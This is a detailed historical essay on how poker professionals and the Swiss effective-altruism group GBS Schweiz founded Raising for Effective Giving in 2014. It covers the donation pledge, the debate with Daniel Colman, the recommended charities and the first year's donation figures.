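# The founding of Raising for Effective Giving by poker players in 2014

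## The poker players and the Swiss group before REG

Raising for Effective Giving (REG) is a fundraising charity whose members, mostly professional poker players, pledge a share of their income to charities that do an unusual amount of good per dollar. The poker professionals Liv Boeree, Igor Kurganov and Philipp Gruissem started it in the summer of 2014 with organizers from GBS Schweiz, a small Swiss group. EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* also lists a fourth player, Stefan Huber, as a founder.

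### Effective altruism and cost-effectiveness

GBS Schweiz promoted effective altruism, the idea of using evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good for others with given resources. The term also refers to the movement that grew up around the idea. Lucius Caviola, one of its Swiss advocates, describes it on his website as the question of what we should do with limited resources if we aim to do the most good.

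Effective altruists compare charities by cost-effectiveness, or how much good a charity does per unit of money. One common measure is the cost of saving a life. *Effective Altruism*, a 2014 introduction by GBS Schweiz's German ally, the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, relies on the work of GiveWell, which evaluates charities working on world poverty. GiveWell's researchers had looked at hundreds of these charities. For many kinds of aid, they found no evidence of any effect, and they judged some charities several orders of magnitude more effective than others. By those estimates, the choice of charity can matter more than the size of the gift. If one charity is two orders of magnitude (100 times) more effective than another, giving it $1,000 does as much good as giving the other $100,000.

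The German introduction gives the example of deworming, where €200 protects several hundred children from serious worm diseases, at less than a euro per child. It also retells the philosopher Peter Singer's story of a man who walks past a pond and sees a child drowning. He can wade in safely, but he will ruin a €500 suit. Most people think he should obviously do it, and Singer argues that they should then also give up €500 of luxuries when the money would rescue someone far away. The story is an argument for giving, while cost-effectiveness is meant to determine where the money goes. The deworming figure and the story aren't quite as comparable as the German foundation suggests, because the figure is the price of treating a child and the story is about saving a life.

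### Tournament money

Poker players pay a fee, called a buy-in, to enter a tournament, and the top finishers split the prize money. A high roller is a tournament with a very large buy-in, often $25,000 to $100,000. The largest buy-in before REG was $1 million, for the Big One for One Drop in Las Vegas in July 2012. Guy Laliberté, the founder of Cirque du Soleil, came up with the tournament for charitable reasons. The Local's *WSOP BIG ONE* (2012) reported that two Germans entered, Tobias Reinkemeier and Philipp Gruissem. Gruissem helped start REG two years later.

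Poker reporters rank players by their cashes. A cash is the prize money a player wins in a tournament before buy-ins and backers' shares are deducted, so it can be much larger than the player's profit. For example, a player might enter twelve $100,000 tournaments in a year, win $1.5 million in one and win nothing in the rest. The record books would show a cash of $1.5 million, but after $1.2 million in buy-ins, only $300,000 would be left. If backers paid half the buy-ins in return for half the prizes, the player would keep $150,000 before tax, a tenth of the published figure. With four more losing entries, the player would have lost money that year.

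Players are used to looking beyond single results like these. They judge a decision by its expected value (EV), the average of its possible results weighted by probability. A bet that wins $300 one time in three and loses $100 the other two times makes about $33 on average. Players call such a bet "+EV" even though it usually loses.

### The five Germans

Gruissem and Kurganov belonged to a circle of five young German professionals that also included Reinkemeier, Max Altergott and Fabian Quoss. In early 2014, Erik Fast put their combined live cashes for 2013 at about $14 million in *Q&A With Poker Super High Roller Extraordinaire Philipp Gruissem*, an interview for the magazine Card Player. Each of the five cashed for at least $1 million. Gruissem led with $4,494,419, nearly a third of the total, after seven final tables and three titles: a $50,000 high roller at the World Series of Poker's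 Asia Pacific festival and two consecutive events on the World Poker Tour's Alpha8 series.

Fast warned that the group had probably also spent more on buy-ins than almost anyone. Gruissem said that earlier in his career, backers had paid his entry to some tournaments in exchange for a share of the winnings. How much the five took home in 2013 is unknown.

Asked how they had done it, Gruissem credited the group. He told Fast that its members always shared their thoughts and work with each other, while players from other countries mostly studied alone. He was just as firm that they had been "extremely lucky on top", and he had a point, because a year of high rollers includes fairly few tournaments. He said he kept moving up in stakes because the competition in a $100,000 event was almost the same as in a $25,000 one, so it made sense to play the bigger game.

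Gruissem started playing poker for a small side income while studying mechanical engineering in Aachen. He noticed that he was doing badly at both and could only be good at one. He dropped out of university and met Kurganov at around the same time. According to the wiki biography *Philipp Gruissem*, he began playing live tournaments in 2009 and finished 28th in the 2011 World Series of Poker for a little over $240,000. His live cashes had passed $8 million by the time of Fast's interview. Later that year, he won a €25,000 high roller on the European Poker Tour for $1,378,059, his largest cash up to then.

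Kurganov was born in Saint Petersburg and moved to Germany with his family as a child. His first live result was 119th place at the PokerStars Caribbean Adventure in 2010, which paid $20,000. In April 2012 he won the €25,000 high roller in Monte Carlo for $1,425,874. The next year he reached three final tables at the Aussie Millions in Melbourne and won more than $1 million there. He won more than $1 million again that year by finishing sixth at the GuangDong Asia Millions.

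### Liv Boeree

Boeree is English and has a degree in physics and astrophysics from the University of Manchester. She learned poker in 2005 on a television show in which professionals coached beginners. Her breakthrough came in April 2010, when she won the main event of the European Poker Tour at San Remo. She talked about the win a few days later in Monte Carlo, in Card Player's *2010 PokerStars EPT Grand Final* (2010). The prize was €1.25 million, which Goldstein (2014) gave as $1.6 million in *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities*, a report for American public radio.

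Her tournament record up to 2014 depended far more on that one result than Gruissem's did on any of his. But she was probably better known outside the game than any of the five Germans. The gambling site PokerStars signed her to its team of sponsored professionals in September 2010, and from 2011 to 2013 she co-hosted a weekly poker program on British television.

### GBS Schweiz

The Swiss organizers, by contrast, came from German-speaking secular humanism. The Giordano Bruno Foundation (Giordano Bruno Stiftung, or gbs) is a German think tank. According to its *Think Tank for Humanism and Enlightenment*, it wants to establish a humanistic and evidence-based alternative to the traditional religions. It works partly through regional and university groups. GBS Schweiz, an association under Swiss law with its seat in Basel, was one of its local chapters.

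It is only partly clear how a humanist chapter became an effective altruism group. Singer may have been one link, since he had received an award from the German foundation and had founded The Life You Can Save, an organization whose members give away a fixed part of their income. The earliest dated evidence of the idea among the Swiss is a talk that Caviola gave at the University of St. Gallen in 2012, on choosing a career for its impact on the world. By 2013 the group's spending reflected the idea. About 70% of it went to grants to other organizations that year, according to accounts kept online by the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), the successor to GBS Schweiz. About 25% paid for Sentience Politics, a campaign for animals that pushed, among other things, for more vegetarian and vegan meals in public canteens. Individual donors supplied 93% of the income, and membership fees supplied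 the rest. By 2014 effective altruism had become a joint project of the Swiss group and the German foundation.

GBS Schweiz also had a sister association in Basel, Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH). There were two associations partly for practical reasons. EACH obtained tax-deductible status a little earlier, so some large early donations went there, and it hired some of the staff. Together they allocated 795,369 Swiss francs in donations in 2014. Of this, 62% went to other charities, often because donors had chosen the charity themselves. REG's share was 47,812 francs, or 6%, of which GBS Schweiz paid 37,883 and EACH 9,929. GBS Schweiz is usually named as the Swiss co-founder, but about a fifth of that money came through EACH.

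Much of the group's other work that year looked like student organizing. Local chapters in Basel, St. Gallen and Bern held a total of 40 talks and meetups. The group also ran two three-day camps, published around 70 blog posts and furnished an office.

Two people stand out on the Swiss side, though evidence of their exact positions in 2014 is limited. Goldstein presents Adriano Mannino, a Swiss philosopher who studied ethics, as Boeree's counterpart in founding REG, but doesn't mention GBS Schweiz. Caviola calls himself a co-founder and former director of the EAF, but gives no dates and no title at GBS Schweiz. He was probably involved by 2014, since the EAF grew directly out of GBS Schweiz.

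The name changed after REG's first year. In November 2015 GBS Schweiz transferred all its activities and funds to a new foundation in Basel, the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus (Effective Altruism Foundation in English). EACH dissolved on 15 December. The German foundation kept a project of its own until the end of 2017 and then handed it over completely, according to Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Effektiver Altruismus*. The Effective Altruism Foundation has been in liquidation since 16 December 2024.

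This has left some confusion about who founded REG. Later sources often put the EAF among the founders, or describe REG as one of its projects, as Caviola does. That is fair from late 2015 on, but the EAF did not exist in the summer of 2014, and the financial accounts for that year have columns only for GBS Schweiz and EACH.

### How they met

Goldstein gave the fullest account of the meeting in December 2014. Some time after her San Remo win, Boeree and a few other professionals began talking at tournaments about what they were contributing to the world. Mannino was looking for people who would decide where to give by ranking charities. Mutual friends put the two in touch, and Boeree travelled to Switzerland and had dinner with him. "They completely sold me," she told Goldstein. Her "they" suggests that someone else was with Mannino, but Goldstein names nobody else.

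Boeree has told the story elsewhere with a different emphasis. In an interview that Giving Compass carried, she said she met "these effective altruists, who are all scientists", and that they told her to use numbers and look at the data. In that version, she either left out Mannino, who is a philosopher, or counted him as a scientist.

Accounts differ on who approached whom. In 2017 the blog cricketfan24, in *WSOP*, reposted an older article on charity in poker, whose tournament results date it to the 2016 World Series. According to that article, the players made the first move when Boeree, Kurganov, Gruissem and a couple of others, wanting to give, consulted several people outside poker. The German foundation instead said in 2014 that GBS Schweiz had won the players over to effective altruism and then founded REG with them. Each account credits the side that its writer was covering or belonged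 to. The accounts don't really conflict, since players who already wanted to give could still have needed someone to persuade them where to give.

The dates are harder to establish. In the reposted article, Boeree recalls starting to question a life of nothing but poker "two years ago". She was probably rounding, because exactly two years before the summer of 2016 would be very close to REG's launch, leaving only a few weeks for the conversations, the dinner and the planning.

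The evidence is firmer for Gruissem, who was already giving and called himself an effective altruist when Fast spoke to him at the PokerStars Caribbean Adventure in January 2014. Part of his money was for people who organized events to spread the idea, and he described them as "super smart", with a big vision. Fast identifies the recipient only as "the Effective Altruism charity". That could well be the Swiss group, since one of its two associations had almost exactly that name. If so, Gruissem knew the organizers at least half a year before the launch. He might have been one of the mutual friends, but neither Fast nor Goldstein says so.

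In the spring of 2014, PokerNews, a poker news site, made a video called "Giving Back to Gain More" at the final of the European Poker Tour's tenth season, so the poker press had covered the subject before REG launched publicly. Boeree's dinner could have taken place before or after the video, or even before Gruissem's interview. The only certainty is that it came before REG's launch at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas that July.

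## Why the founders gave and why they chose poker players

Gruissem started giving money away before REG existed. He told Fast that he had lost his motivation after four or five years of nonstop poker. He had a little money in the bank and couldn't think of another reason to play. He then decided to try to be an effective altruist. He decided poker was what he did best, so he kept playing and gave away 10% of his earnings. He said that knowing he could give more if he played better got him back on track when playing wasn't fun.

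He chose his first charity mainly by how many hours of school people would get per dollar. He expected the benefit to spread, because people who go to school can teach their own children what they learned. That charity was the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which fights parasitic worms with pills. Sick children miss school, and effective altruists believed that cheap health care raised attendance more per dollar than most spending on education did.

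Gruissem then decided that paying people to win over other donors might be even smarter. Peter Hurford's *Giving now currently seems to beat giving later* explains a related argument, which effective altruists call the haste consideration. If you persuade one person to give as much as you would have given in your whole life, you have doubled your impact. A reader commented under the post that if you back the wrong charity, the people you recruit may back it too. Gruissem was already paying others to do roughly what REG later did among poker players.

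Boeree was more worried about what she would leave behind. In her interview with Goldstein, she recalled asking, "What are we really contributing to the world?" She feared people would remember her and her friends only for being good at a game and making some money for themselves. Answering a question about another player in *Poker questions asked and answered*, the professional Gavin Griffin wrote that almost every professional who isn't a sociopath has this worry at some point. He added that a rich player who dislikes inequality can easily find a way to do something about it.

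Mannino had trouble finding an audience for ranking charities, which means calling some of them worse than others. He told Goldstein that newspapers had criticized the idea and wanted to "uniformly praise all altruist efforts". According to Goldstein, Mannino therefore needed people who had money, were a little coldhearted and understood ranking, as poker players understand that three of a kind always beats two pair. Boeree fits the description. When people object that you can't apply mathematics to lives, she answers that you can, and that the alternative is to stick your head in the sand.

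The explanation may be a little too simple, since Mannino and Boeree met through mutual friends and Gruissem was comparing charities by school hours before REG began. The card ranking is also a weak comparison, because even casual players know it. Professionals have the rarer habit of judging large bets by their expected value, and a donor who chooses a charity by its cost-effectiveness has to do much the same.

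### Colman's complaint

Kurganov's reasons are clearest in a dispute with another player. Daniel Colman, a 23-year-old American professional, won the second Big One for One Drop in the summer of 2014. According to Card Player's *Daniel Colman Wins $15.3 Million In 2014 Big One For One Drop* (2014), 42 players paid $1 million each and Colman won $15,306,668. Laliberté's clean-water charity, the One Drop Foundation, received $111,111 from each buy-in, almost $4.7 million in total. Reinkemeier finished fifth and won just over $2 million.

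Colman turned down interviews, except for a short one with ESPN about the charity, and hesitated even to pose for photographs. After some reporters and fans criticized him, he wrote a forum post of about 450 words. It begins "First off, I don't owe poker a single thing", a line that FlowingData's *Variance be damned* (2014) reprinted.

He thought poker was bad for almost everyone who plays it. Variance, the swings of luck in the game, can wipe out months of a professional's good play, and he found that the stress leads to unhealthy habits. He would never recommend the career to anyone. Amateurs, he wrote, lose far more than the winners win, and many of them can't afford it. He objected to advertising for gambling, as he did to advertising for cigarettes and alcohol. He admitted he was conflicted about making money from a game that exploits people's weaknesses.

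Daniel Negreanu, the Canadian professional who had finished second, told Card Player right after the final that he completely respected Colman's silence. In a blog post on 5 July, *My Two Cents on Daniel Colman "Controversy"*, he suggested another course, in which Colman could keep playing, warn others about the dangers of a poker player's life and use his money to make a difference.

### The reply

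REG's founders took up that suggestion on 25 July in GBS Schweiz's *Helping people through poker* (2014), which had first appeared on REG's own site. GBS Schweiz filed the post under Kurganov's name, but it had a second author whom the byline doesn't name. Both writers call themselves co-founders of REG and refer to professional players as "us", so the second may also have been a player.

They first address the stress, arguing that a person who wants to do good with millions of dollars has to earn them somewhere, and that other careers that pay so well are probably just as stressful. Many poker professionals would also do worse in those careers, so poker is likely to be their choice with the highest expected value. This is a fair answer for people who have already succeeded, but Colman was warning people who hadn't started, and few of them will ever play for $15 million. Successful players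 are also subject to variance. Boeree told Goldstein in December 2014 that she'd had no poker winnings to give since REG's launch.

The two writers "completely agree" with Colman about the losers, but they reply that every career harms somebody. A charity that buys office computers supports terrible working conditions in the factories and adds to climate change, yet nobody concludes that charities should close. The two writers judge an action by whether it helps more people than it harms. If it does, they consider it +EV for the world and think you should go ahead unless you can find something even better.

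Kurganov and his co-author then consider what would have happened if someone else had taken your place, which they call replaceability. If you don't win the tournament, another player will. The losers lose their money either way, so you cause much less harm than it seems, and the other player would probably have given less to effective charities. They admit that each additional professional makes the life look a bit more attractive to newcomers, some of whom will lose. They weigh this against the chance that successful players will speak openly about poker's dark sides.

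The third step is the good that the winnings can do. The two writers cite the charity Deworm the World, through which a donor can protect 1,000 children from parasitic worms for $500 a year. Gruissem drew the same lesson from visiting projects in Uganda: "In Uganda, I can help 1,000 people with $500." He said that sum wouldn't really help even one person in a rich country. The writers conclude that players can help far more people than they harm, and that the harm is less severe.

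Finally, they address Colman's silence, arguing that if he believes poker does harm, he should accept every interview and use it to warn people and encourage others to donate. They add that if poker's harms were the worst in the world, most charitable money should go toward reducing them, but that extreme poverty is much worse. They replace the motto Colman had mocked, "gain wealth, forget all but self", with "Forget self, gain wealth!" and write that a player should feel more conflicted about not playing and not donating.

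This last step is weaker than it looks. Colman didn't want anyone to use his image to promote poker, but a generous champion on television promotes it very well. REG also needed big prizes and famous players to raise money, which gave it some interest in the game's popularity. Colman's refusal still got his criticism into the poker press, and a few polite interviews might have attracted less attention.

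### What replaceability can excuse

Replaceability reduces the harm a player is responsible for but doesn't remove it. Kurganov and his co-author claim only "considerably less counterfactual harm". How much less depends on who would have taken the seat. Suppose a professional wins $300,000 from other players in a year, and a slightly weaker professional would have won $270,000 from the same people. Then the first player's presence costs the others $30,000. If nobody would have taken the seat, it costs them the full $300,000.

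In high-roller tournaments, a player who leaves is probably replaced by another strong professional, and the losers are mostly other professionals and rich amateurs. In Colman's tournament, a hedge fund manager was the first player out and a businessman just missed the prizes. Colman's point about money people can't afford to lose applies much better to small games and online poker than to the founders' opponents, most of whom could afford their losses. But the people drawn into poker by the founders' fame would often start at lower stakes, where his point applies more.

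Some people will reject the argument whatever the numbers are. A pickpocket can't defend himself by pointing out that another thief was working the same train. Poker differs from theft because the losers choose to play, which also makes it easier to defend than the charity's computer purchase, since factory workers in near-slavery have barely consented to their work. But consent means less if a loser is addicted, which was Colman's point about weakness. The computer comparison is also flawed because the charity would be happy to buy from a decent factory, while poker players can only win the money they donate if somebody else loses it.

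### What $500 buys

Giving What We Can's *Evidence Action*, a profile of the organization that runs Deworm the World, also puts the cost of deworming at around $0.50 per child, and Evidence Action's *Giving Multiplier × Deworm the World* now puts it below that. The program reached 183 million children in 2025.

But treatment is so cheap and safe that health workers and teachers give the pills to everyone without testing, so not all of the 1,000 treated children would have worms. GiveWell (2025) reported surveys from Kenya in which about 32% of children had soil-transmitted worms in 2012 and about 6% did in 2021 and 2022. At the 2012 rate, $500 would have reached about 320 infected children, at about $1.55 each. At the later rate, it would reach about 60, at more than $8 each. These estimates are rough because they leave out other worms and the benefit of preventing new infections.

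Kurganov and his co-author were too confident when they wrote that deworming "demonstrably" increases school attendance and later earnings. In August 2022, GiveWell removed four deworming programs, including Deworm the World and Gruissem's SCI, from its list of top charities because its new criteria required a high likelihood of substantial impact. GiveWell explained in *Changes to our top charity criteria and a new giving option* that its views on the programs hadn't changed. It had always valued deworming as a very cheap treatment with a small chance of large income gains later in life.

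A poker player would recognize this as a +EV bet that usually loses. That is still a good reason to donate, but it is not the same as a proven benefit. The Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming charities comprehensive summary* gives a more skeptical assessment. It reports only small effects on long-term wellbeing, some positive and some negative, and none statistically significant.

When GiveWell made its 2025 grant, it said that it no longer considered deworming a high-priority area and intended to reduce its funding over time. One reason is the success in Kenya, where children now have far fewer worms to treat. GiveWell still estimated that most of the program in Nigeria was 11 to 15 times as cost-effective as handing out cash. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) estimated that its past grants in India were about 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark. The estimate ranges from 2 to 16, depending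 on how much of the rise in treatment would have happened without the program's help. Surveys by the Indian government and by researchers working with Evidence Action gave different figures for how far infections had fallen. None of this makes deworming a bad choice in 2014, when it was among GiveWell's top recommendations.

The post's figure for child deaths is worse. Kurganov and his co-author wrote, without giving a source, that about ten million children die every year as a result of extreme poverty. The United Nations estimated that between six and seven million children under five died each year in that period, from all causes. The post's argument still holds, because six million deaths are a much larger problem than poker. But deworming prevents few of these deaths. GiveWell funds it for its effects on income and quality of life, so the post's remark that many of the people helped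 "would otherwise even die" is a much better fit for a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria.

### Giving 2% or 10%

Kurganov and his co-author never say how much of the winnings a player has to donate. Gruissem gave 10% of his earnings, while REG asked its members for at least 2% of their winnings. The gap is smaller than it looks because the 2% applied to gross winnings, before subtracting buy-ins. According to GiveWell, REG estimated that this generally comes to between 5% and 10% of net income. This implies that a typical member keeps between 20 and 40 cents of every dollar of gross winnings.

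Fast didn't ask Gruissem whether by "earnings" he meant profit or cashes. The player in the earlier example cashes for $1.5 million and has $300,000 left after buy-ins. If Gruissem meant profit, this player would give $30,000 under his 10%, the same as under REG's 2% pledge. If he meant cashes, the player would give $150,000, or half the profit.

The same player's $300,000 profit is money that other players lost. The table shows how much good each donated dollar must do, relative to the harm of each lost dollar, for the total good to equal the total harm. The last column assumes, as before, that a replacement would have won $270,000 and given nothing.

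| Gift | Nobody takes the seat | A replacement wins $270,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (2% of cashes) | 10 times as much | The same |
| $150,000 (10% of cashes) | 2 times as much | A fifth as much |

Even the hardest case, 10 times, looks achievable. If a dollar spent on deworming does 11 times as much good as a dollar given to a poor family, and the family needs that dollar more than a rich amateur in Las Vegas does, the gift easily meets that threshold. It would still do so at the bottom of GiveWell's range for India if a dollar is worth at least five times as much to the family as to the amateur, which seems likely. So for high-stakes players the conclusion holds at 2% as well as at 10%.

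A dollar lost by someone gambling with the rent can do many times the usual harm, through debt or a broken marriage, and no one in the exchange tried to estimate how often this happens. Kurganov and his co-author compared the number of people helped with the number harmed, which tells you very little if a typical child gains slightly and some losers are ruined. They added that the harm was less severe, but for the worst-off losers the opposite is more likely. Adding up the benefits and harms also assumes that helping a child in Uganda can make up for a loss to someone else who gets nothing back, which effective altruists usually accept but many other people don't.

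The 2% pledge is also hard to defend as a stopping point by the founders' own standard. They wrote that a +EV action is right unless a better one is available, and most winning players could obviously do better by giving more. A low pledge makes sense as a way to get more players to join.

### Giving now or later

Another objection came from the poker player Rupert Elder, who argued in August 2014 that leaving money to charity in a will may do more good than giving it now. Louie Helm wrote a reply, and Mannino and Lukas Gloor wrote another together. A reader later added both replies to the list of articles in *Giving now vs. later* (Wise, 2013).

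Effective altruists already knew the general arguments about whether to give now or later. Donors who wait can invest their money and may learn more about what works. In favor of giving sooner, Wise noted that people may become less altruistic as they age and never give at all, and that visible giving encourages others. That last reason mattered especially to REG, because gifts planned in wills would hardly help it recruit players. Poker players also have a particular reason to give early, since they may spend the money they keep for later on buy-ins.

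Deworming has since provided evidence both for giving early and for waiting. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Timing of philanthropy* points out that the problems the best charities work on may be solved in the meantime, so later gifts would achieve less. This is roughly what happened in Kenya, where a player who waited would have found far fewer infected children to treat. But that player would also have known about GiveWell's later doubts and could have chosen a different charity.

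## The launch in July 2014 and the first members

REG started on 3 July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas, two days before Negreanu published his advice to Colman. The Series gathers a large share of the world's tournament professionals for several weeks, so the founders could talk to many potential members in person. The trade site Pokerfuse had published a story about REG by 11 July.

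### Who counts as a founder

Sources differ on who founded REG. They usually name Boeree, Kurganov and Gruissem, often with the EAF as a fourth founder, although it took that name only in 2015. The EA Forum lists Huber instead of the EAF and describes all four people as professional players. Its list relies on REG's own team page as it stood in 2022. REG should know its own founders, but that version of the page dates from eight years after the launch.

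People who spoke to reporters in 2014 gave shorter lists. The Swedish professional Martin Jacobson, an early member, said in an interview with Rodriguez (2014), *Martin Jacobson Discusses His 2014 World Series of Poker Main Event Win*, that his friends Gruissem and Kurganov had started REG with "a couple of people in the business world". He did not name Boeree. A month later, Goldstein named Boeree and Mannino and mentioned "a few other people".

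Most of these differences are easy to explain. Jacobson named the founders he knew, and Goldstein was telling a story about a poker player and a philosopher. The business people are harder to identify. Jacobson may have been loosely describing the Swiss organizers, or he may have meant Huber or someone who is on none of the lists. We can safely call the three players and the Swiss group founders. Mannino has a good claim as an individual because Goldstein interviewed him within six months of the launch. Huber was probably a founder too, but the evidence for him is later and weaker.

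### The early staff

It is even less clear who did the daily work in 2014. Huber's job, if he had one, is unknown. Dickens (2015), a donor who spent about 100 hours comparing charities before choosing one, refers to Ruairi Donnelly as REG's executive director and thanks Tobias Pulver for answering questions about REG's plans and its reach among players. Either man could have been there from the start or joined after the first season.

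REG was small. One effective altruist recalled hearing secondhand in 2014 that Pulver and Gloor, who had written one of the replies to Elder with Mannino, thought one and a half full-time positions were enough for it. REG's spending is consistent with this. Dickens gives its expenses for 2014 as $52,318, which at that year's exchange rate is almost exactly the 47,812 francs in the Swiss accounts. One and a half positions at $70,000 a year each would cost about that much for half a year, with nothing left for travel. REG's people did travel to tournaments, so the pay was probably lower.

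### The pledge

Under the most detailed version of the pledge, members commit to donating at least 2% of their gross tournament winnings and at least 3% of their cash game profits every quarter. The pledge uses profit for cash games because players bet their money directly and there is no prize to take a percentage of.

Other descriptions are looser. Some mention only income, and PokerGO News, in a later article on charity in poker, put the pledge at 2% of players' "yearly profit". The wording greatly affects the amount pledged. If a player pays $800,000 in buy-ins over a year and cashes for $1 million, 2% of the winnings is $20,000, or a tenth of the $200,000 profit, while 2% of the profit is $4,000.

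The gap between a pledge on winnings and a pledge on profit is wider in a losing year. A player who wins $1 million in prizes after paying $1.1 million in buy-ins has lost $100,000, but still owes $20,000 under a 2% pledge on winnings and nothing under a pledge on profit. The pledge on winnings is harsh in such a year, but it is easier to check, because tournaments publish their prizes and nobody publishes a player's total buy-ins. The tournament pledge probably did apply to gross winnings, since that fits REG's estimate of 5% to 10% of net income. If so, tournament players gave a larger share of their profit than cash-game players, who could give as little as 3%.

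Boeree said she'd had no winnings to give since the launch, but Goldstein's paraphrase of her remark is too brief to show whether the pledge applied to gross winnings or to profit. If it applied to gross winnings, she would have owed something after a single cash, even if she had lost money overall. She may have had no cashes in those months, or she may have been thinking of profit.

Poker players had been asked for a percentage of their winnings since at least 2003, when Rafe Furst and Phil Gordon, two professionals on the board of an American cancer charity, started Bad Beat on Cancer. (A bad beat is a loss with a hand that was a strong favorite.) Its members gave at least 1% of their tournament winnings, and by May 2010 it had raised more than $3.2 million, according to the Prevent Cancer Foundation (2010). That is around $460,000 a year. Some players gave much more than 1%. Andy Bloch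 pledged 25% of his winnings that year and said, "I hope my pledge costs me two million dollars."

REG doubled the minimum, but the more important difference was where the money went. Bad Beat on Cancer raised money for one cause, which its founders already supported, while players who joined REG agreed to give first and then chose from a list of charities that REG considered unusually cost-effective.

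### The charities on the list

In December 2014, Goldstein described that list as a handful of charities, including ones that provided deworming medicine and bed nets against malaria. The biggest and best-known charities weren't on it. One key criterion was the cost of saving a life. The charity examples in the July reply to Colman had also all concerned world poverty.

Later lists of recipients are longer and more varied. They include other poverty charities, such as GiveDirectly, which hands out cash, and animal charities such as The Humane League, Mercy For Animals and the Nonhuman Rights Project. They also include the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to reason better, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

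It is uncertain how many of these were on REG's list in 2014. One of the longer lists refers to the Pokerfuse story of 11 July, so MIRI could have been on REG's list from the first week. But neither Goldstein nor the reply to Colman mentions AI, and the donation figures that Dickens took from REG's quarterly reports show nothing for MIRI until the second quarter of 2015, when it received $53,000. AI risk was therefore at most a minor option for REG's first members.

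The animal charities, by contrast, received quite a lot of money in 2014, although the poker press and the radio report give little indication of this.

### How players joined

The founders recruited mainly through friendship. Jacobson knew two of them, and Pulver said in 2015 that REG had been most successful at convincing players through personal contact. He estimated that about 70% of high-earning players had heard of REG by then, but many of them had never had much to do with it. They seem to have known the name from publicity.

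REG received plenty of publicity for such a small group. Gruissem and Kurganov went on the PokerNews podcast, and the magazine Bluff Europe covered REG in September. The reply to Colman also helped, because it presented REG's case in an argument players were already having. In mid-November, the Swiss newspaper Tages-Anzeiger ran an article comparing the players to Robin Hood. REG had 87 members at about that time.

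Members also wore a patch with REG's initials on their sleeves at tournaments. Players often wear sponsors' patches because television cameras film the people at a final table for hours. REG's patch advertised the charity in the same way. It also made the player's promise public, so anyone who won a large prize on television while wearing the patch would find it embarrassing not to donate.

### Jacobson and van Hoof

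The patch got its largest audience at the World Series of Poker's Main Event, which decides the game's world champion. In those years, the tournament paused in July when nine players were left and resumed in November. In 2014, two of the nine, Jacobson and the Dutch professional Jorryt van Hoof, were REG members.

They may have joined before or after reaching the last nine. The order matters because recruiting a finalist would be expected to raise much more money than recruiting an ordinary entrant. Ninth place paid $730,725, according to the Las Vegas Sun (2014), so by August a finalist's pledge was worth at least $14,600.

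Van Hoof began the last day with the most chips and finished third for $3,806,402. Two percent of that is about $76,000, but it is unclear how much he gave. Jacobson was eighth of nine in chips when play resumed in November. He eliminated van Hoof, beat the Norwegian Felix Stephensen for the title and won $10 million. News of his $250,000 donation through REG came out in February 2015. It was 2.5% of the prize, $50,000 more than the pledge required. Whether the pledge was calculated on winnings or profit made little difference here, because the entry had cost only $10,000.

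Jacobson told Rodriguez that he supported REG because it had screened its charities carefully and connected players to ones that used their money responsibly. He thought many charities were scams that paid their executives huge salaries and spent only a small fraction of donations on helping anybody.

This is a good reason to want advice, but the founders had a slightly different one, which was cost-effectiveness. A charity can be honest and pay modest salaries but still spend all its money on something that barely works. Jacobson was speaking a week after the biggest win of his life, so he may have understood the distinction and left it out. His answer still suggests that players could join REG without fully accepting effective altruism.

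### The money in 2014

REG counted about $407,000 in donations for 2014. The table totals donations by Dickens's categories, with his three kinds of animal organizations combined.

| Recipient | July to September | October to December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBS Schweiz | $18,000 | $126,000 | $144,000 |
| Animal organizations | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| All others | $20,000 | $93,000 | $113,000 |
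| Total | $38,000 | $369,000 | $407,000 |

In REG's first year, only the last quarter of 2014 had a donation total large enough to include Jacobson's whole gift. If REG counted it there, he gave 61% of the year's total, and everyone else gave about $157,000, an average of around $1,800 for each of the other 86 members. If van Hoof paid his 2% by the end of the year, the average for the rest was below $1,000. Many members had probably given little or nothing yet, since they had joined recently and most poker prize money goes to a few people.

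In 2014, animal organizations received 37% of the total, GBS Schweiz itself received 35%, and the "all others" row made up only 28%. Most of the money in that row over REG's first year went to charities that GiveWell recommended, the kind that Goldstein's listeners heard about. Jacobson may account for much of this distribution. The other charities received only $93,000 in the last quarter, so if his gift was counted in that quarter, at least $157,000 of it went to GBS Schweiz or animal organizations.

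The gifts to GBS Schweiz came to almost three times what REG cost to run that year. An organization that advises donors and also accepts their money can benefit from its own advice. REG published the amounts, so Dickens could count them, and the Swiss group spent much of its income on grants to other charities. Even so, these gifts don't belong in a measure of how much REG raised for others. The Effective Altruism Foundation (2019) later agreed and removed donations to itself and to REG from its figures for 2014 and 2015, writing that the new numbers differed only slightly from those in the old annual reports. But removing the whole GBS Schweiz row would cut the 2014 total by more than a third, to $263,000, so the annual report may already have left out some of this money.

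### What REG itself caused

Some people who donate through a fundraising group would have given the same money to the same charities anyway, so the group does not cause all the donations that pass through it. Gruissem was giving 10% of his earnings before REG existed, so if REG counted his gifts, it deserves little credit for them.

Dickens had signed the pledge of Giving What We Can, whose members promise a share of their income to effective charities, but he admitted that he and many of his friends would have donated just as much without it. He thought REG's case was much better, because most of the poker players it approached had no previous connection to effective altruism. In his view, even those who would have given large sums anyway would almost certainly have chosen much less effective charities.

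Another outside donor reached a similar conclusion in Aceso Under Glass' *2015 donations* (2015). The blogger distrusted most fundraising charities, especially ones that counted pledges of money due decades later, but REG counted only money already given. It also worked with people who had been "donating minimally before" and were unusually open to arguments with numbers. The blogger gave REG $5,000.

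Both donors are persuasive about where the money went, but less so about whether players would have given at all without REG. Bad Beat on Cancer had raised millions from poker players by 2010, so at least some of them were used to giving away a percentage. Jacobson told Rodriguez that players want to give back and that REG "makes this really easy", which suggests he might have given to another charity if REG hadn't existed. In that case, REG changed where his $250,000 went, and its value depends on how much better the new destination was. An effective altruist would say the difference can be enormous, while someone who thinks cancer prevention is about as good as a campaign for animals would say REG achieved very little with that gift.

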